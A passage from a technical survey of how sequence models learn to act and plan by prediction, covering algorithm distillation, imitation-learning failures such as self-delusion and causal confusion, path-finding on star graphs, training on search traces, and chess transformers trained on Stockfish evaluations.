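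*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) argues that algorithm distillation is also a form of posterior sampling. The paper shows that a perfect model infers the task from its context and then acts as the recorded algorithm would in that task. However, if the algorithm chose its actions using only its history, and the context contains all of that history, then knowing the task doesn't help predict the next action. The model can copy the algorithm without identifying the task. Inferring the task helps when part of the history is missing, either because the context is short or because the researchers removed parts of the record.

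### Imperfect records and longer memories

Algorithm distillation needs complete learning histories and DPT needs the best actions. Both kinds of data are unusual, and most existing records come from mediocre agents. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains on such records by giving better actions more weight in the loss. The weight is exp(A/η), where A is the action's advantage over the recorded agent's usual behaviour and η controls how far the model may depart from that behaviour.

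In the earlier choice between a sure payment and a gamble, the sure payment had a true advantage of +0.4 and the gamble −0.4. The recorded agent chose each option half the time. With η = 0.2, the weights are about 7.4 and 0.14, so the trained model takes the sure payment 98% of the time. Dong and colleagues' model matched Thompson sampling on bandits and, in many cases, came close to DPT without needing the best actions. But a second transformer has to estimate the advantages, so this method again adds knowledge about consequences to action prediction.

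Value estimates can also make algorithm distillation more stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithm distillation's return sometimes drops sharply during a new task. They also trained the model to predict its expected return, and added each prediction to its context. In two grid tasks where the agent has to cross a room divided by walls, the average return rose from 0.865 to 0.902 on the harder task and from 0.929 to 0.945 on the easier one. These gains are small, but algorithm distillation already did well on both tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Tarasov and colleagues that added a reinforcement learning objective to algorithm distillation and reported an improvement of about 30%.

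Ma and colleagues address the problem of context length with a model that compresses older steps into a small memory, which it updates each time its short context fills up. They tested it on bandit tasks interrupted after 50 pulls by a run of meaningless steps. In training, the interruption always lasted 50 steps. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context lost the earlier results and had to explore again. A version with a long context handled interruptions of 50 steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. The model with compressed memory matched the bandit algorithm UCB at both 100 and 200 steps.

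In Dark Key-to-Door, Ma and colleagues' model, which has a better memory than ordinary algorithm distillation, earned more reward than that method but less than DPT. They attribute the shortfall to the PPO learner the model was trained to predict, which was far from optimal on the task.

### Larger and changing tasks

Laskin and colleagues left out Atari partly because a single game can last thousands of steps, so several games would not fit in an ordinary transformer's context. They used tasks with short episodes that restart hundreds of times with the same goal, but few practical tasks allow so many attempts.

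Researchers have since trained these models on more varied tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vintix II* that earlier work had extended algorithm distillation to several domains, but that the method still had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. They trained a DPT model on hundreds of tasks and report clear gains on tasks kept out of training.

A model that succeeds on new tasks may still fail when a task changes partway through. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that old evidence in the context can then mislead it. In the two-armed bandit, suppose the right arm wins 20 times in a row and then turns bad. A DPT trained on arms that never change would need 20 losses in a row just to return to its initial probability of 40%. Run and Ding argue that tests should also measure how quickly a model recovers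 from a change and whether it can ignore outdated evidence.

Learning histories also don't show a model everything it needs for harder tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier failures of algorithm distillation on tasks where the agent has to earn reward while limiting a cost, such as one for touching hazards. With a simulated car, algorithm distillation rarely reached the hidden goal. With two simulated running bodies, its return stayed below zero in every episode.

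Kwon and colleagues argue that the model can learn only the behaviour that appears in its histories. The recorded algorithm improved over time, but its histories did not show how to search efficiently for an unknown goal. They therefore replaced the learner with a teacher designed to demonstrate efficient search. In the navigation tasks, the teacher searches without information about the goal's location until it receives its first reward. An expert policy then uses the result of the search.

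## Predicting an agent that runs experiments

Kwon and colleagues' teacher demonstrated how to search for a hidden goal. An expert can also search for hidden causes by changing one variable and checking which others change. Two variables may rise together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and it's usually impossible to tell which from records of the variables alone. Critics of machine learning sometimes cite this as a basic limit on models that learn passively, from records alone.

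*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a passive learner can partly overcome this limit if the records it learns from include experiments and it can run its own experiments once it is in use. The paper compares such a learner to someone who reads a textbook about past experiments and then carries out new ones.

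### Imitating an experimenter

The main task has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph changes in every episode. The agent starts with five experiments. In each, it makes an *intervention* by setting one variable to 4 or −4, and sees the values of all five variables before and after. The agent is then given a goal variable, which it has to make as high as possible by intervening.

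The expert in the recorded data experiments on every variable in turn, then takes the best action for the goal. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the expert's actions, using only graphs in which variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. In the harder of two tests, D was also the best variable to change, so the model had to choose an action that had never helped with this goal in the training data. The model still earned close to the best possible reward in both tests.

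A simple rule could also earn some reward, so they compared the model's choices with those of four baselines.

| Baseline | What it does when asked to raise a variable |
|---|---|
| Highest value | Repeats the experiment after which the variable was highest |
| Largest change | Picks the experiment that changed the variable most, and reverses it if the change was downward |
| Total correlation | Changes whichever variable has the steepest statistical relationship with the goal variable |
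| Partial correlation | Does the same after controlling for the other variables |

The model's actions matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any baseline's action. The first two baselines can go wrong because the task shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose E depends on A with strength 1.5 and on B with strength 0.8, and the expert happened to set A to −4 in one experiment and B to 4 in another. Ignoring noise, E is −1.2 in the first (−6 before shrinking) and 3.2 in the second. Both baselines then choose B, although setting A to 4 would raise E to 6.

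A model that gets this right must correct for the shrinking, but it doesn't need to reconstruct the whole graph. It could estimate how much each variable affects E and pick the one with the largest effect. The results therefore show that the model can use its experiments to pursue a requested goal under new causal relationships, but not that it represents the graph or plans with it.

The model did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments, in both training and testing, with a phase in which the agent only watched the variables. It also did worse when the training data was less varied. The original data covered 1,277 graph structures. With 428, the model transferred less well to the test graphs, and with 195 it did poorly.

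Another version of the task had ten variables, with five marked as relevant. The expert experimented only on those five. The model learned to do the same for combinations of variables that it had never seen marked together, so it had not just memorised a fixed series of experiments.

### What explanations add

A second set of tasks used images of objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. It first gets three trials with a magic wand that can change an object's features, so it can make an object unique in one feature and check whether picking it earns a reward. In the final trial, it has no wand and must choose between objects that are each unique in a different feature.

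Models trained on an expert's records succeeded with new combinations of features and harder arrangements of objects. However, they also learned to predict written explanations, such as that the hidden feature was shape and the chosen object was the only square. Models trained without explanations learned and transferred much less well.

Another experiment shows more clearly what the explanations contributed. In its training data, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the actions and rewards could not show which feature determined the reward. When the test separated the features, models that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The models learned which feature to use from the explanations, and could not have learned it by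 predicting actions alone.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and put four example games in its prompt. The correct feature was always one of two in these examples, and was a third in the test. Chinchilla succeeded with the new feature when the examples included both explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither. Including only explanations or only reasoning also helped.

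The example games always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could choose its experiments by copying the sequence. In another version, the expert stopped experimenting once it found the correct feature. When texture was the correct feature only in the test, these examples contained no experiments on texture, and Chinchilla's performance dropped drastically. Chinchilla's success therefore depended on suitable demonstrations as well as on what it had learned in training.

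*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares more recent language models with people on such tasks. It reports that some models match adults at identifying the full causal hypothesis but may still differ from them in how they choose tests and evidence. The comparison doesn't isolate what the models learned from passive training.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no cycles, and that their agents had few possible actions. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. They also cite earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues, in which behaviour cloning did poorly on a causal learning task and a Decision Transformer did somewhat better only when forced to explore.

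### When the expert knows more than the model

Imitation can fail when the expert acts on information that the model lacks. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the correct door. The model's data record which door the expert opened and that the prize was there, but not how the expert knew.

The model learns to open each door half the time. Suppose it opens the left one. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

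P(prize on the left | left door opened) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The right answer is 0.5, because the model chose without any information about the prize. The model's calculation would be correct if the expert had opened the door. Its error is to treat its own action as evidence about the hidden fact that guided the expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion* and illustrates it with a similar game that uses boxes.

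Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a). An intervention breaks the link between the hidden fact and the action, so the model can learn only from what the action leads to. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards, the two calculations are

ordinary conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

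where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. Before the model sees what is behind the door, the probability that the prize is on the left therefore stays at 0.5.

The error is harmless if the game ends after one choice, but it can be harmful over many. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a five-armed bandit. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm wins with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25.

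Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, to a third. But ordinary conditioning also multiplies these odds by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. The losing pull therefore doubles the odds. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model settled on a wrong arm twice. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs.

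The same error made a model trained on perfectly informed experts keep pulling a losing arm in the two-armed bandit described earlier. Correcting the error gives posterior sampling, which the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned from labels of the best action.

### What the remedy requires

A network trained on the expert's records cannot make this correction by itself, because its predictions don't separate the evidence in an action from the evidence in its result. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the model acts while an expert who knows the hidden fact is available:

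1. The model predicts the expert's next action.
2. It samples an action of its own from this prediction, and that action goes into its history.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation, and the loss penalises the model for having given that action a low probability.

The model's history now contains choices it made without knowing the hidden fact, so it learns to rely on the results of those choices rather than on the choices themselves.

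A fixed dataset can't replace this expert. If the model opens the left door when the recorded expert opened the right one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that starts with the left door may come from a game with the prize in a different place. More records of the same kind don't help. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such records alone as an open problem.

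Other researchers have the model practise in the environment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) that methods that train on the model's own behaviour can recover from early mistakes, with or without an expert to consult. Models trained only on the expert's records often repeat their own past actions, and on several control tasks they did worse with access to the history than without it. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the model learns to infer the hidden fact by exploring, then uses that inference in training and in new tasks.

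Training a model on its own attempts can correct its predictions without improving its actions much. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect success after setting the last five, even when it had guessed. Training on its own attempts, with failures marked, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

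Douglas and colleagues also describe a similar mistake about future actions. In a card game, playing three diamonds always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Suppose a model learns from random players and is asked to win. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because most random players who start that way later make a losing play. But after starting with a diamond, the model itself would always play the other two. Retraining it on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond to a half, and a second round raises it to two thirds. The model's predictions match its own later actions better as more of its training data comes from its own play.

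### Causal confusion

A model can also fail when it has all the information the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained to predict braking from camera images can achieve a low error by braking whenever the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. This is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the road and drives better.

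de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. The models then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra information improved the model's predictions on new demonstrations but lowered its score when it played.

In a driving experiment in a realistic video game, a model that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But when the models drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, while the other averaged 3.38. A model can therefore be better at predicting an agent and still perform worse as one.

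Their solution is to train one policy that can use or ignore any combination of inputs, then run experiments in the environment with different combinations and keep those that earn high returns. In two control tasks, this found the true causes after tens of episodes. Asking an expert what to do in selected situations also helped in these tasks, but not in the Atari games.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying the previous action as a common form of causal confusion and proposes a remedy that doesn't require access to the environment. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to focus a cloned policy on the relevant parts of an image. The section on recorded video game play considers whether larger models suffer less from causal confusion.

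These failures don't contradict Lampinen and colleagues' results, because their expert chose its experiments without using hidden information. Its choices revealed nothing about the graph beyond what the experiments' results showed, so the model could correctly interpret the results of its own experiments the same way as the expert's.

| Case | What the expert used | What the model sees | What happens when the model acts |
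|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on a causal graph | The results of its experiments | The same kind of results | It can discover new causal relationships |
| Prize behind a door | The prize's location | The expert's choice, but not the location | It mistakes its own choice for evidence |
| Brake light | The road | The road and the brake light | The light no longer predicts when braking is needed |

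### Experts who have to explore

A model may learn nothing about exploration from a well-informed expert. One remedy is to hide information from the expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people controlled a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. Some saw the hole's shape on camera, while others saw it masked and had to try different positions. The recordings kept the full images in both cases, so only the demonstrators' behaviour differed. The table gives the cloned models' success rates after training on square and star-shaped pegs.

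| What the demonstrators saw | Square and star (familiar) | Plus and ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|
| The full image | 71% and 67% | 20% and 17% |
| The image with moderate noise | 100% and 88% | 96% and 79% |
| The image with severe noise | 46% and 38% | 21% and 54% |
| The image with the hole's shape masked | 96% and 96% | 100% and 96% |

Demonstrators who can see the hole may insert each peg with movements suited to its shape, while the others need a procedure that works for many shapes. Severe noise helped much less because the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time.

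Maze games gave similar results. People who saw only their immediate surroundings took an average of 51.6 steps to reach the goal, compared with 28.6 for people who saw the whole maze. Models trained on the longer routes did better in new mazes than models trained on the shorter ones, even when extra demonstrations of the shorter routes made the total number of steps equal.

Zisselman and colleagues derive an upper limit on the cloned policy's shortfall. One term in it is proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks in the training data and I measures how much the demonstrators' view revealed about which task they faced. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, as does demonstrating four times as many tasks. These results strongly support learning from exploratory behaviour, but the tasks didn't require the model to discover causes and then use them for a new goal.

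*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) instead trains a model to explore on request, using demonstrations that need not show deliberate exploration. The model learns to predict an expert's actions from a history of visited states and a number measuring how well that history and the expert's next steps together cover the range of expert behaviour. In use, the model receives its own history and a request for high coverage.

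For example, a robot asked for a cup should try a different cup if the first was wrong, rather than move its arm at random. Wagenmaker and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed standard cloning and reinforcement learning in simulations and on a real robot. It works like return conditioning but uses coverage instead of reward, so the model's exploration depends on a label that the researchers calculate from what the demonstrator did next.

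## Finding paths in graphs and mazes

Even a complete record of an expert's actions usually leaves out the calculations behind them. For example, the route a search algorithm returns omits the dead ends it explored. Path-finding is a good test of whether a model can learn to plan from such routes, because researchers know exactly how many steps ahead it must look to make each choice correctly. The Decision Transformer's shortest-path experiment used the same graph and goal throughout. Later experiments gave the model a new graph or maze each time, so it couldn't succeed by memorising routes.

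### A star with five arms

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces the *star graph* as a minimal test. Several separate arms of equal length lead out from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the start (say, node 7) and the goal (say, node 58), and has to output the path between them.

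| Arm | Path |
|---|---|
| Correct | 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 58 |
| Wrong | 7 → 25 → 9 → 61 → 14 |
| Wrong | 7 → 33 → 86 → 20 → 47 |
| Wrong | 7 → 71 → 5 → 94 → 36 |
| Wrong | 7 → 50 → 18 → 2 → 69 |

Only the first step involves a choice. A model could follow each arm outwards until it finds 58, but working backwards is easier. The node before 58 is 3, the node before 3 is 40, the node before 40 is 12, and 12 is next to the start, so the first step is 12.

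During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one. Once its input includes 12, it only has to find the connection that begins with 12 and copy the other end, 40. It can find 3 and 58 the same way. A model that guesses the first step and copies the rest predicts 80% of the steps correctly in training, because it gets the first step right one time in five and the other three every time. When it has to produce a path by itself, a wrong first guess takes it down the wrong arm, so it gets only 20% of paths right.

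Unlike the brake light that misled the cloned driver, the copying rule remains correct when the model acts. But once the model has learned the rule, its only remaining training error is on the first step. Learning that step alone is hard because one wrong look-up in the backward chain makes the answer no better than a guess. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each of four stages, only one of 10,000 combinations might work, and nearly correct ones would not reduce the error. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the problem becomes much easier if the network is predisposed to use the same operation at every stage.

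### Guessing the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs for each combination of number of arms and arm length. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, produced the correct path. The lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
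| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 3.5 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 49.2 | 0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the models score close to random guessing. A smaller transformer and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, also scored about 20% on the five-arm graph. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random first step in the input, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows that during training, the model learns the steps it can copy, then memorises the first steps in its training data, while its accuracy on the first step in new graphs stays at chance.

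Hiding the earlier nodes during training prevents copying, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests that it learned to work backwards. This takes considerable look-ahead, but GPT-2 Large failed on the largest graphs, and the models trained from scratch succeeded in only one case, where the graph had two short arms.

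Reversing the path, so that the model outputs the goal first and the start last, worked in many more cases. This order removes the choice, because the model can look up each node from the one it just output. The result shows that the models can perform every look-up the solution needs, but not that they can look ahead.

Removing the copyable steps did not help. When GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, it scored 18.9% on the five-arm graph. Predicting the rest of the path seems to help only if the model has to compute it rather than copy it.

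### Training data with easier versions of the problem

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure comes from the unusual design of the task and not from a general weakness of next-step prediction. He trained small transformers on a continuous supply of new graphs, and found several changes to the data that made the task learnable:

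- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the input
- choosing a goal at a random point along the arm
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and then testing on stars.

All of these create easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is 40 instead of 58, for example, the model needs only two backward look-ups to find the first step. Once it has learned this, it can extend the procedure to a more distant goal. The copying shortcut is still available in some of these versions, so removing it isn't essential.

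These results show that ordinary next-step prediction can learn the task. But none of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and the results depended on details of the training. With a setup closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, including a fixed dataset, choosing random goals succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, he trained models to pair the first node of each arm with its last node before giving the path. The models could identify both groups of nodes but usually could not match them, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The main difficulty seems to be tracing an arm rather than choosing between arms. Tracing an arm back from the goal is a simple form of planning, because it shows which action leads there. But a model that fails at it may lack only this component of planning and still be able to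 compare options.

More general graphs give similar results. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) finds that transformers can learn to search if the training data have the right mix of problems. It also identifies the path-merging algorithm that a trained network used, which is better evidence of internal planning than a high score alone. However, the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither using larger models nor having them write out intermediate steps solved this.

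A different weakness is combining segments of several training paths into one route. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that performance drops substantially on such routes, much as it did for return-conditioned models that had to stitch trajectories together.

### Predicting more than the next step

Another solution is to change what the model has to predict. In *multi-token prediction*, it predicts the next several steps at once, so it can't copy all of them from the previous node. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this consistently beats ordinary training on star graphs and other planning tasks. But it may not be enough on harder graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four steps at once failed on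 a five-arm graph, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming nodes solved it perfectly.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains the network to predict its own next internal state and reports close to 100% accuracy on every star graph tested. It also finds that multi-token objectives, which can improve planning on graphs, make a model worse at predicting the next word.

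*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later part of the path into the training text as a subgoal, without changing the model's architecture. The trained model could then write its own subgoals and complete paths of length ten on a two-arm graph.

The training paths in these experiments contain no record of a search, yet the models learn to find new paths, so the correct actions can contain enough information to learn from. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since the failure persists even with plenty of data. Frydenlund's successes show that the same objective can work on different data. The failure therefore comes from combining this objective with the original star graphs, where a model can predict nearly every step without finding out where the first one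 leads.

### How far ahead models can look

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can plan without writing anything down in *The Depth Ceiling*. They asked for only the first node of the path, so that the model had nothing to copy. They also trained each model on a single path length, so that it couldn't learn from easier versions of the task. The table gives the longest paths on which the models did better than chance. Fine-tuning means further training on the task.

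| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Training from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The small transformer's success fits with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because the shortest paths Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four steps. Models usually went from perfect scores to guessing when the path grew by one step. Larger models did much better with ten arms than the small one did, but size helped much less with longer paths. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, and models released since March 2026 may do better.

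The models seem to have more trouble discovering a procedure than carrying it out. No model learned from fine-tuning on paths of six, seven or eight steps, but some models trained on shorter paths did better than chance at those lengths. On longer paths, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too far from the start, as if the model had traced the arm back from the goal and stopped too early.

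When there were three or more arms, the small transformers that succeeded concentrated their attention on the path between goal and start, which also suggests that they traced the path backward from the goal. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether altering the networks' representations changed their choices, so the evidence for internal planning is incomplete.

Some training methods help models find longer paths. Xu and colleagues report that small models in earlier work planned at least 15 steps internally after training on a mixture of short and long problems. Models that learned to write out the backward path solved graphs with 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

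### Training on the search itself

In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of searches by A∗, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Such records show how a planner reached its choice. A∗ keeps a list of places to explore and always picks the one with the lowest total of the distance from the start and the estimated distance remaining to the goal.

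In the small city with the café, every square on the northern route has a total of 4. The muddy square at C2 has a total of 5, which is 4 to reach it plus 1 for the remaining step to the café. A record of the final route includes only the northern squares, but a trace of the search can also include C2 and the higher total that made it a worse choice.

Lehnert and colleagues compared models trained on the trace followed by the solution with models trained on the solution alone. On mazes, the trace models did much better with 100,000 or fewer training examples. In more than 90% of test mazes, the trace models reproduced a trace and solution thousands of items long without error. The solution-only models nearly caught up with enough data.

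The researchers also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives results on 200 new puzzles.

| Model | Size (million parameters) | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trace and solution | 45 | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, after three rounds of further training | 45 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
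| Solution only | 175 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Trace and solution | 175 | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution only | 757 | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The solution-only models did well here, so a model can learn to solve difficult planning problems from actions alone. The traces mainly reduced the number of examples and the model size needed, but they also made the sequences 10 to 100 times longer, which offsets part of the benefit.

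Searchformer is the trace model after further training on its own solutions. For each training puzzle, the model made 32 attempts. If the shortest attempt with an optimal solution was shorter than the original record, it replaced that record, and the model trained again on the updated records. This is a form of filtered behaviour cloning on the model's own output. After three rounds, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than A∗'s on the puzzles it solved optimally, though its solutions were no better, since A∗'s were already optimal. The improvement depended on an external check of each solution as well as on prediction.

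### Learning from mistakes and dead ends

A∗ searches always end in a solution, but less reliable searches can be useful too. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18, because 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. A written search in the paper's data goes through 30 intermediate results before reaching 18.

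A transformer trained on 500,000 searches generated with 12 simple strategies solved 51.3% of new problems, although only 57% of those searches had found a solution. A transformer trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.7%. The model trained on searches had learned to try an option, abandon it and go back. It also had to calculate the result of each operation itself, so it needed some knowledge of what its actions led to. It made about two arithmetic errors per search.

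Part of the search model's advantage comes from having more attempts. Its answer counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in the search, while the other model could give only one solution. The search model also did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it had learned from.

Further training on its own correct searches raised the model's success rate by about 5 percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct, short searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the recorded searches had failed to solve, although a different one of the 12 strategies might have solved some of those. They solved about 4% of the problems that none of the strategies could solve. The models therefore improved slightly on the recorded agents, using feedback about which answers were correct.

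### Whether models use the searches they write

A model that writes out a search before its answer may not rely on that search. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) examined models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained on mazes and found many cases where a correct solution followed an invalid search trace. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained a model on A∗ traces from 500,000 mazes. The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind, but the link between the length of its traces and the difficulty of the problem was fragile.

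*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a more direct test that trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace was followed by the solution to a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and fell only when the data mixed the two. Traces may therefore help on mazes partly because the training data follows a consistent pattern, and not because the model learns to search. This explanation fits Countdown less well, because the answer there is part of the search, and a trace from a different problem would not contain it.

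Traces are not always necessary either. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) trained a model of 8 million parameters to predict multiple steps, using Lehnert and colleagues' maze data without the traces. This model solved 85.5% of mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, while a model nearly twice as large, trained to predict only the next step, solved 13.3%. The smaller model also compared well with the models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained on traces from 100,000 mazes. The solutions alone therefore contained enough information for a model to learn to navigate these mazes, but the larger model mostly failed to learn this by predicting one step at a time.

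## Chess models trained to predict moves

A model can't play chess well just by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a new one and the best move often depends on replies several moves later. Several models now play strongly without searching through continuations during the game, but what we can conclude from their success depends on what they learned to predict.

Some models learn to predict the moves in human games, which reflect calculation, habit and mistakes. Others learn from Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They predict either the move Stockfish selects or its estimate of the chance of winning.

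Leela Chess Zero, another engine, learns from games against itself. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how a tree search chooses the moves in these games and how the network learns from it:

1. Leela's policy network gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards promising moves.
2. The search follows these moves and the replies to them. A second output of the network, the value output, estimates the result from each position that the search reaches.
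3. Moves with a higher probability or a better estimated result receive more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most.
4. The policy network learns to predict the share of visits that each move received.

If the search visits one move 300 times and another 100 times, the network's target is 75% for the first and 25% for the second. The network is therefore trained directly to predict a planner. But it learns only from the search's final visit counts, while the maze and Countdown models learned from traces of a search.

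### Strong play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the chess engine Stockfish's skill a transformer could learn. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing.

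The largest model has 270 million parameters. It receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The table compares it with engines that use search and with the same engines' policy networks without search. Leela follows the training method of AlphaZero, an earlier engine. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.

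| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the transformer's training data, so memorisation can't explain its score. But the transformer was still about 400 points weaker than the engine it had learned from. Leela's policy network was 566 points weaker than Leela with search. The value output accounts for part of that gap, because choosing the move with the best estimated result already raised Leela's rating to 2418.

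Giving Stockfish more time to search did not clearly help the models that learned from it. In a test with smaller models, puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% as search time increased from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move, with no steady improvement. The models therefore seem to be limited mainly by how well they can learn from Stockfish, rather than by how well Stockfish plays.

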